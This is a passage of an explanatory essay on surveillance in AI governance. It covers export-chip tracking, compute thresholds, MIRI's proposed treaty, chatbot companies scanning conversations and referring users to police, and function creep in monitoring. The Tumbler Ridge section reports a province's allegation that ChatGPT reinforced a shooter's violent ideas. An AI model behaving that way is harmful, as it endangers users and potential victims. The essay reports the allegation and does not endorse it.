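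The final text was not yet public, but *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) offered a full version in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for every exported advanced AI chip. The department could choose on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, location checks by timed signal, or another method that works. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, or any physical change to the hardware.

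In March 2026 the chip makers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. A few weeks later, Eastland reports, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the US would have to use its software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. The objection that tracking is infeasible now looks weak, although smugglers might still be able to fool the tracking.

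*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a campaigner with no legal training, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" on-site audits, not random ones. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move its smuggled chips out first. Rehman also wants the record of chips to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an AI treaty. That would be a new use for the record, which Congress is considering as a way to stop smuggling to China.

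### Sastry and colleagues' guardrails

Compute monitoring could expose personal information and trade secrets, and it could give too much power to whoever controls the chips. To limit these risks, Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

- Exclude small-scale AI computing, and all computing that has nothing to do with AI.
- Develop and use methods of monitoring that protect privacy.
- Use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm has occurred.
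- Periodically review which computing technologies are under control.
- Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

US lawmakers have gone furthest with the first. Huizenga's text covers only chips that their makers designed or marketed for data centres, and it directs the Commerce Department to keep updating the definition so that this stays true. Its requirements do not extend to chips inside the United States. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the same distinction when he defended a related bill on chip exports. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the issue were only war games on an Xbox, "I should have absolutely no business having a say".

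Privacy gets weaker protection. The department would have to consult privacy experts and prioritise reducing confidentiality risks when it later develops stronger mechanisms, but the text does not require it to choose the mechanism that reveals the least. This matters less than it would for a household device, because the recorded users would mostly be companies.

The text would require the department to assess the mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more, mainly to find improvements. The department would not have to consider whether the location checks were still needed. The assessments would stop after about five years, but the checks have no end date. The department could waive the requirements only if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its existing export-control powers had failed to deal with competition from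 foreign chips that the requirements do not cover. None of these conditions concerns the privacy of anyone on the record.

Whether current law respects the third guardrail depends on how dangerous one thinks Chinese access to these chips would be. The rule and the bill are export controls, and their supporters talk mainly about military rivalry. These measures are evidence that governments can monitor AI hardware, but they were not designed to prevent the kind of catastrophe Bostrom describes.

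### Does this leave everyday life alone?

For now, watching chips and data centres mostly preserves privacy, solitude and refusal, as defined at the beginning. Nobody has to register a laptop or games console under these measures, and checking a chip's location reveals nothing about a user's conversation with a chatbot.

Checking what a chip is doing could intrude on privacy more than checking where it is. The chips that train AI models can also run them for customers, so an inspector checking a data centre for secret training has to distinguish it from ordinary use. A badly designed system might do this by looking at the customers' data. Sastry and colleagues suggest "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", which would show a regulator what sort of work the chips were doing without exposing its content. They list it among mechanisms for policymakers to explore, and say that some ideas for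 governing compute still need fundamental research.

Developers might also learn to train a large model on many small groups of chips connected over the internet. Each group could be too small to need monitoring. To find such a project, a regulator would have to look for connections between small groups of computers, and most of those groups would belong to people doing something else.

### The falling threshold

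The compute needed for a given capability falls as researchers find algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls three-fold a year, based on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The paper concludes that the smallest group of chips a regulator has to monitor would shrink by the same factor each year.

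Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10^26 FLOP today. A consumer graphics card, the kind people buy for games, might sustain about 100 trillion operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year of continuous running. The training run therefore needs about 33,000 times as much compute as the card can supply in a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of years until one card is enough is

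*t* = ln(33,000) / ln(*r*).

Somebody who owned 100 cards and could make them work together would get there sooner:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | One card | 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | about 15 years | about 8.4 years |
| 3-fold | about 9.5 years | about 5.3 years |
| 6-fold | about 5.8 years | about 3.2 years |

In each case the training would then take another year. The figures in the table depend heavily on the yearly rate, which nobody can know in advance. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once.

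Graphics cards are getting faster, which would shorten the real wait. But the wait could be longer if a single card doesn't have enough memory for the model, or if a method that saves compute in a data centre saves less on a home computer. By the time anyone could train the model at home, large companies would have much stronger systems, and defenders might be using them. That would help more against a computer virus than against a germ, because people still have to make and distribute vaccines.

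The calculation is too rough to give a date, but it shows that monitoring large hardware is only a temporary safeguard. A government can try to stop algorithms from improving to the point where a dangerous skill needs only a household computer. If they reach that point, it can extend the monitoring to households, or accept that its monitoring no longer covers the skill and rely on other defences.

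Reviewing thresholds periodically does not avoid this choice. More powerful ordinary computers are a reason to raise a threshold, since a fixed one will cover more harmless machines, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they make runs below it more dangerous. *Taking control* (2023) proposes an international body to regulate advanced AI, which would update its compute thresholds to account for new techniques. If the body lowered them every year, they would eventually cover the computers that the first guardrail is supposed to exclude.

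### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues choose to stop algorithmic progress. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Their proposal is the strictest discussed here. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country, and its agreement would control AI training, chips and research.

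Under the agreement, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect a family or a small office. The limit is stricter than the American rule, which starts at about 750 chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower training threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

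The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would exempt safe, specialized uses such as self-driving cars. The reason for the ban is that better algorithms would force the chip limit down. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, an equally strict limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and to a single graphics card with a tenth of an H100's speed in about four and a half. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and write that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so".

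This protects households by observing a much smaller group. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and inspections. Inspectors would have continuing access to the monitored data centres. Coalition members would interview AI researchers, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence to check that nobody was doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

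Watching that many people is less intrusive than watching 8 billion, but an algorithm is much harder to find than a data centre. A researcher can work one out at home, and the only evidence may be notes and conversations. Scher and colleagues want the checks to be non-invasive, but the less inspectors learn about a researcher's private work, the less sure they can be that nobody is breaking the ban. Researchers could face questions about their ideas for decades, since the agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and the exact conditions for ending it have not been settled.

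### The surveillance-state objection

Critics have long argued that measures like these lead to a surveillance state. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, warned in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and might do more harm than good. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, uses the phrase "police state panopticon" for the enforcement a moratorium on AI would need, and asks readers to consider the precedent.

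The usual reply is that the monitoring covers only large hardware. This is true of the current US measures, and it answers anyone who thinks they resemble the freedom tag. It is less reassuring about the future, because it holds only as long as dangerous training needs large hardware. A government may also prefer a system that reveals more than it needs to, even when engineers have designed a more private one. And if people come to depend on AI for most of their work, the power to decide which AI systems may exist will affect them even if nobody watches them.

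Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They also mention that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. This precedent shows that such powers are possible, but it gives little reason to think that governments will use new ones carefully.

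Scher and colleagues' comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is and who would control it, and experts disagree about both. It also makes their promise to leave home computers alone harder to keep. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. If the research ban failed and a graphics card became enough to build superintelligence, a government that accepted that argument would find it very hard to accept their moral objection to monitoring people's homes.

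## How AI companies monitor private conversations

Companies that run chatbots can already see what people type. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both scan conversations for signs of danger and sometimes report a user to the police. This is universal monitoring, and someone typing to a chatbot in an empty room is not in solitude, because the company scans the conversation and could report it.

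### From a message to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how the company handles users who may be planning violence. Such a user might spend several evenings telling ChatGPT how much he hates a former colleague, then ask when the car park at her office is usually empty.

OpenAI relies first on ChatGPT's own replies, which don't require anyone else to see the conversation. It trains the model to refuse requests for instructions that could enable violence, and to direct users in distress towards professional help or people they trust.

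Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories), AI models that reason about a passage, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. The question about the car park looks harmless by itself, but OpenAI says some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. To find such a pattern, software has to connect tonight's question with the anger in last week's conversation, so the company has to keep earlier conversations for at least a while.

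If the software flags the man, a trained reviewer looks at the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in his behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the case, find that he broke OpenAI's rules, or pass it on for closer examination. Human review protects innocent users, because a reviewer may recognize that someone the software mistook for a criminal is a crime novelist. It also means that a stranger reads something the user may have told nobody else. OpenAI restricts reviewers' access and requires confidentiality, but it doesn't mention telling users when a reviewer has read their conversation and found nothing wrong.

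When OpenAI finds a serious enough violation, it aims to close the account immediately, ban the user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones, though the user can appeal. Most cases go no further, but investigators examine a small number in more depth, using structured criteria to judge the risk. OpenAI then notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because somebody planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, weapon and date.

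| Step | What OpenAI examines | What moves the case forward |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Users' messages, files and behaviour | Signs of a policy violation or harmful activity |
| Human review | The flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and past behaviour | A violation, or signs that the user may commit violence |
| Account action | The reviewer's findings, and any appeal | An offence that justifies a ban |
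| Deeper investigation | The overall level of risk | Signs of serious harm in the real world |
| Police referral | The investigators' assessment | An imminent and credible risk to others |

OpenAI sets every threshold in the table, and no court has to approve a referral. The rules are stricter when the police request the data. Under a policy on government requests that took effect on 1 January, OpenAI discloses user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a search warrant, or if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The police therefore usually need legal authority to read a suspect's chats, whereas OpenAI can look for suspects among its own customers and report them to the police.

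Anthropic appears to follow much the same steps, judging by a criminal case in Florida. Its software flagged a conversation, an employee read it, and the company decided that the threat was credible and told the police. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also publishes reports on government requests for user data, including preservation requests, in which an agency asks the company to keep an account's data while the agency obtains the legal authority to see it. These reports cover information that governments request, unlike a police referral, in which the company volunteers it.

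### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's decision not to call the police about one user has shaped much of the debate over police referrals. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, OpenAI flagged the user's account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. It deactivated the account but did not alert the police, and the user kept using ChatGPT through a second account.

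In February 2026 the same person, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI shared the chat logs with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not having alerted the police.

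British Columbia announced on 7 July that it had hired lawyers in Canada and the United States, according to *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel* (Hitchins, 2026). It sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September in the US district court in San Francisco, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. By then, Tom's Hardware reports, there were already 37 other US lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

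The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers concluded that the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that the company's leaders overruled them, saying the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for reporting "credible and imminent" threats. The province also claims that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent ideas, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". These allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it. Sharma says OpenAI has refused to show the province the conversations, so the public can't judge how alarming they were.

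OpenAI has said that it decided not to call the police partly out of respect for the user's privacy. The province answers that the company's privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. OpenAI also had a name, an email address and an approximate location for both accounts. If the province is right, OpenAI was free to call the police.

According to the province, the software flagged the user before the shooting and the reviewers understood the danger, so more scanning would not have changed the leaders' decision about the first account. The second account, which OpenAI failed to stop, is a stronger argument for closer monitoring. But according to the complaint, the company already had identifying details for both accounts, so it might have connected them without collecting anything new.

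Nobody can be sure that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. The call would have come about eight months earlier, and much would have depended on what the police found and what the law allowed them to do. They might have found a weapon, or a frightened family that wanted help. They might also have spoken to the user once and closed the file.

The lawsuit concerns ChatGPT itself as well as OpenAI's failure to report the user. The complaint criticizes an instruction to "assume best intentions" in the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave. A model that became more cautious as a conversation turned violent could reduce the danger without reporting anybody, although it would sometimes refuse to help crime novelists.

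OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it was strengthening its criteria for police referrals, according to arcanistzed in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. The wording changed little in the April account. OpenAI still requires a risk to be imminent and credible, much like the threshold it allegedly applied in 2025, but says a user need not reveal a target, a method and a time. How many more people OpenAI refers to the police depends on how its staff interpret "imminent", and the company can change that interpretation without changing the published rule.

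### Referrals that led to criminal cases

In another case, OpenAI did alert the FBI, about a 25-year-old man who had worked as an analyst at Goldman Sachs, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian article based on a report in the German newspaper Bild. His 21-year-old girlfriend in Florida had broken up with him by telephone because she was afraid of how he would react. He discussed her habits and favourite places with ChatGPT, then described how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill her. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the FBI passed the warning to investigators in Palm Beach. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation, ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years, and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun.

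This is about as strong as a case for referral could be. The messages identified a particular woman, she already feared him, and the referral led to a court order protecting her. But the case still can't establish that he would have attacked her. If the police step in and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the man may never have gone beyond writing about it.

The Florida case involving Anthropic is less settled. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) relies on the local broadcaster WINK News for its details. A woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. After Anthropic contacted the police, prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary". Wilkins reports no conviction and gives no evidence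 that she had a weapon or had prepared an attack.

The word "diary" recalls Warren and Brandeis, who thought the law should protect even a trivial diary entry. But few people would want Anthropic to ignore a credible threat to kill. Unlike entries in a paper diary, the woman's words went to a company. If she believed she was writing only for herself, she had lost control over them without knowing it. A court may also have to consider whether a person threatens anybody by typing to a machine.

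Two publicized cases can't show how well referrals usually work. Reporters and police have much more reason to talk about a warning that led to an arrest than about a visit to someone who had been writing a horror story.

### How many people OpenAI reports

OpenAI said in a post on 30 October that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The post did not break the number down by place or outcome, or give a figure for any earlier quarter.

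ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026), so two hundred referrals in three months is about one for every 6 million weekly users. The rate per person is even lower, because more people use ChatGPT over a quarter than in any single week. An ordinary user's chance of being referred to the police is therefore tiny.

The number of referrals is a poor guide to how many people have had their conversations read. If the software flagged one in 100,000 weekly users, reviewers would look at about 12,000 cases a week, or 156,000 a quarter, which is 780 for each referral. That flagging rate is invented, because OpenAI has not published the real one. The real rate would be much more useful than the number of referrals for judging the loss of privacy.

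OpenAI also did not disclose in its post how many accounts it had banned or how often the police concluded that a user had posed no danger. The second figure would be the most direct evidence of false positives. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. The first report will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not said whether the data will include error rates.

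OpenAI does publish accuracy figures for another kind of detection, a classifier for images of child sexual abuse that it announced in November. In early tests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, the classifier flagged 48 per cent fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones. Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be right. Accuracy is harder to measure for violence, because a reviewer can usually see whether a picture shows abuse but can't see whether a user would have attacked somebody. OpenAI could still report what the police found after each referral, if the police told the company.

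Governments also ask OpenAI for data much more often than they used to. Some requests are for non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment records, and others are for content, meaning the conversations or files themselves. Emergency requests concern a risk of death or serious injury.

| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
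| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The 2024 figures come from OpenAI's report for that half-year, and the latest ones from its *Trust & transparency* page. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, requests for content nearly doubled, and the other two kinds nearly tripled. User growth may explain part of the rise. Another likely reason is that more investigators now know that people tell chatbots things that make useful evidence.

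In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests and one of ten emergency requests. These totals exclude secret national security demands, which US law lets the company report only as a range. The range for that period was 0 to 249.

OpenAI now appears to contact the police in emergencies far more often than the police contact OpenAI. It made over 200 referrals in three months of 2026, after receiving 28 emergency requests in the previous six months. The statistics on government requests that technology companies have published for years therefore miss most of this activity.

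### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, and to be open about when they report users who intend to harm themselves or others (Canadian Heritage, *Government of Canada introduces legislation*, 2026). They would also need protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence (Karadeglija and Lee, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*, 2026).

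The bill would require a company to disclose its threshold for reporting dangerous users to the police, but it would let the company choose that threshold and would not require it to report anyone. If such a law had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to publish its threshold, but could still have decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. The government and the public could at least have objected to the threshold before anyone died.

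According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*, the bill would not oblige companies to search for harmful content, though later regulations could require technology that stops people from uploading images of child sexual abuse. The bill covers publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, if they have enough users or the government designates them. Penalties for offences could reach C$20 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

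The duties do not apply to private messages on social media, so they would not cover a teenager's message to a friend, but the same message to ChatGPT would be part of a regulated service. This difference makes some sense because the bill mainly concerns what the chatbot answers. But a chatbot company can't easily prepare for a crisis without paying attention to what users tell it, so the bill may encourage monitoring that it does not require.

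Much depends on rules that nobody has written yet. Mondaq's *Bill C-34* counts more than 30 separate powers for the new Digital Safety Commission to make regulations, and how many users a service would need before the law applied to it is still undecided.

The bill passed its second reading on 29 October, according to *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, an article in Rebel News, which opposes the bill. The House of Commons heritage committee was still examining it in late November. The bill must then pass the House and the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Setting up the regulator should take another 18 months, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. Even if Parliament passed the bill early in 2027, the regulator would probably not be ready before the middle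 of 2028.

### Whether companies should have to report threats

A stricter law could require AI companies to report credible threats. Its supporters can point out that the companies already read the conversations. If a reviewer has concluded that a user may kill somebody, a duty to call the police need not expose anybody else's conversation. The law would also take the final decision away from executives, whose interests differ from the public's. Reporting customers may drive other customers away, while staying silent does the company no harm unless an attack follows. Sharma argues more generally that laws have not kept pace with AI and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, Narcity reports.

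There are precedents for disclosing private information to protect people from harm. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. Many US states also expect a therapist to act if a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

Without such a law, lawsuits may set the threshold. Besides the cases over Tumbler Ridge, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Each court will judge the warning signs after a disaster, when they are easiest to recognize. A legislature could instead set a threshold in advance and consider the people a company might wrongly report.

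Opponents can reply that neither precedent fits very well. An abusive image is itself illegal, whereas a violent conversation may be fiction, a bad joke or a plan. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, but OpenAI's reviewer has only a transcript written by a stranger, who may live in another country and use slang the reviewer doesn't know.

The penalties could also push companies to report too much. Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation made a similar argument about social media posts to the heritage committee. Western Standard's *MPs hear digital safety bill could push social media companies to censor* quotes his prediction that platforms would "err on the side of caution" and remove lawful speech to avoid enormous fines. If a law punished a company for every threat it failed to report but never for a needless report, the company's safest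 policy would be to report anything doubtful. The police would then have more warnings to check and less time for each, and they would visit the homes of more innocent people.

The Canadian constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the state, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this among the rights that the bill engages. A company that chooses to scan messages can say that it is protecting its own service. If a law required it to find and report suspects, the company would look much more like an arm of the police searching everyone without a warrant.

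A duty might not reach the most dangerous people. Someone carefully planning an attack can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company reads the conversation. The remaining users would include many who are impulsive, ill or unaware that anyone is watching. Some are dangerous, as the Goldman Sachs case suggests, but others may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have persuaded them to get help.

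The objections are much stronger against a duty to search than against a duty to report what a company has already found. A narrow law could require a referral only after a trained reviewer has concluded that a threat is credible and imminent, and protect companies that honestly misjudge whether to refer someone. It could also require companies to publish how many referrals turned out to be unfounded. If British Columbia's allegations are true, such a law might have prevented OpenAI's leaders from overruling the reviewers, but only if the reviewers had considered the danger imminent eight months before the shooting. Without the imminence requirement, the law would cover more cases like Tumbler Ridge, but companies would also refer many more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

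### Age prediction and identity checks

AI companies also try to work out who their users are. OpenAI predicts whether users are under 18 and moves those it believes are to a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults it misjudges can prove their age through a company called Persona. As Bot Mutiny notes, OpenAI has not said how many people it misjudges. OpenAI is also working on applying its stricter limits on potentially dangerous information to users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent.

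Age prediction spares most adults from showing an identity document, but it infers age from everyone's behaviour. An adult whom the system mistakes for a child must either accept an identity check or use a chatbot made for teenagers. This weakens what Westin called anonymity, and it slightly limits the adult's ability to refuse, because they can't get the full service without the check.

Bill C-34 would let children use chatbots but keep those under 16 off social media platforms that haven't earned an exemption. It doesn't say how platforms should check ages. The Justice Centre (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group that wants Parliament to reject the bill, argues that the age limit would force every Canadian to provide identification, verify their age or both. That may overstate the effect, since a platform might be able to estimate most people's ages from their behaviour. But it would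 still have to assess everyone to find the children.

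## How safety monitoring outgrows its first purpose

People who oppose a monitoring system often worry more about what it may do later than about what it does now. Officials may start using it for purposes other than the one that justified it, which scholars call function creep. They may also keep the original purpose but monitor more people or collect more information about each person. If such growth is likely, anyone who judges a measure by its first version will underestimate its harm, and this error matters most when the measure is permanent.

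### The argument that monitoring has no natural stopping point

No monitoring system removes all risk, so officials can always argue for more monitoring. If a system catches nine plotters out of ten, they can point to the one who escaped, and a better system will still miss somebody.

Officials also have personal reasons to expand monitoring. Everyone can see an attack, and investigators can often find a warning that somebody ignored. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to strengthen its criteria for police referrals. But an innocent person may never learn that a stranger has read their conversation. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes the same imbalance among intelligence analysts, who may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one.

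A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a flagged person is planning an attack. Ignoring a real attacker would bring the analyst an amount of blame *M*, and pursuing an innocent person would bring an amount *F*. It is safer for the analyst to pursue the person when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

or when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed attack brings 999 times as much blame as a false alarm, the analyst is better off pursuing anyone with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being an attacker. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 people are innocent. What those people lose affects the analyst's choice only if somebody blames the analyst for it.

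The public could object, but each expansion usually affects each person very little. Few people will spend an evening at a public meeting because a company now keeps their messages for 60 days instead of 30. They may accept many such changes without ever agreeing to the total amount of monitoring.

The argument explains why the pressure to expand might never go away, but it doesn't show that monitoring always expands. False alarms take up staff time, so an overloaded agency has a reason to want fewer of them. Courts and voters also sometimes resist expansion.

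### Telling a causal claim from a fear

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes other people materially more likely to bring about one you oppose. A slippery slope argument is therefore a claim about cause and effect. It can be true even if the two decisions are clearly different, because other people may not stop where you would. It is false if the later decision would have been just as likely without the earlier one.

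Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He lists six ways this might happen. For instance, registration might make people think of owning a gun as a privilege, or discourage some people from buying guns, which would leave fewer voters to defend gun ownership. He finds only two fairly plausible. A register would make confiscation easier by showing the police which homes to search, and it might also give them legal grounds for the searches. He adds that a first step can sometimes make the later one less likely.

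A claim that safety monitoring will expand can be tested against evidence if it identifies who would use the data and why the decision to store it helps them. For example, a company that stores conversations to look for dangerous patterns will have them when a prosecutor arrives with a warrant, which it wouldn't if it had deleted them. "Scanning chatbots will lead to a police state" expresses a fear but doesn't say how scanning would lead there.

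### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near a Covid-19 patient. Phones with the app, and later small tokens, exchanged Bluetooth signals and recorded which other devices had been nearby. The record stayed on the device for 25 days, and health officials collected it only if the owner tested positive. Ministers promised to use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined.

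On 4 January 2021 a junior home affairs minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code already allowed them to demand almost any material they needed. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had made the promise, admitted that he had not thought of the code at the time. The police had used the code to obtain the data once, in a murder investigation.

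This is close to the second route Volokh found plausible for guns, in which a new register makes an older legal power usable. Nobody had to vote to give the police access to the data, because a law written long before the pandemic covered it as soon as it existed.

Parliament passed a law on 2 February, less than a month after Tan's statement. It limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. An official who misused the data could face a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The law restricted a power the police already had, but it approved a use ministers had ruled out when they asked people to join. In May the government made TraceTogether compulsory for entering most shops, restaurants and workplaces, so people who objected to the new use had little chance to refuse.

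The system's use expanded, but only to a limited extent. The government shut it down in early 2023 and said it had deleted all identifiable data except the data from the murder case, which it would keep indefinitely in case of further legal proceedings.

Australia faced the same risk of function creep but acted early. In May 2020 its parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use data from the country's contact-tracing app for other purposes, including ordinary police work. Singapore's problem was therefore avoidable. It arose because the government collected the data under a minister's promise while an older statute allowed uses that the promise ruled out.

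Police outside Singapore also use data that people gave to another part of the state. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and identified this reuse of data as one of the features that enable authoritarian practices. They also found safeguards that existed mainly on paper. But they picked systems used for purposes such as surveillance and predictive policing, so their study can't show how common these problems are among government databases generally.

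### The $10,000 cash report

Since 1972 the US Treasury has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, under a 1970 law meant to help investigators detect crime and tax evasion. At the time, $10,000 was slightly more than a typical American household earned in a year. The threshold has never risen with inflation, so the rule now covers much smaller transactions in real terms.

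| Year | Value of $10,000 in 1972 dollars | Threshold that would have kept up with prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1980 | about $5,100 | about $19,700 |
| 1990 | about $3,200 | about $31,300 |
| 2000 | about $2,400 | about $41,200 |
| 2010 | about $1,900 | about $52,200 |
| 2023 | about $1,400 | about $72,900 |

Banks and other financial businesses filed about 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or 57,000 a day. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that indexing the threshold to inflation would have cut the number filed each year since 2014 by at least 90 per cent. The table may exaggerate the effect on ordinary people, because they now pay for fewer things in cash.

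The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rule in 1974. In a separate opinion, Justice Lewis Powell accepted the rule as it stood but warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions. Inflation then greatly extended the rule's reach without any new regulation for a court to review, much as faster computers would extend the reach of a fixed compute threshold.

The reports do not accuse anybody of a crime, and investigators never look at most of them. But splitting a deposit into smaller ones to stay below the reporting threshold is a federal crime, even if the money was obtained legally.

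The government has sometimes lowered the threshold deliberately. In 2025 the Treasury ordered cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, then raised the figure to $1,000 in September. Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced bills to raise the general threshold to $30,000, less than half its original value adjusted for inflation. None had become law by the end of 2025.

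### Wiretap systems and Salt Typhoon

A 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to build networks that can deliver a suspect's calls to investigators with a court order. The law supports targeted monitoring, but because anyone could become a suspect, the companies need to be able to intercept any customer's calls.

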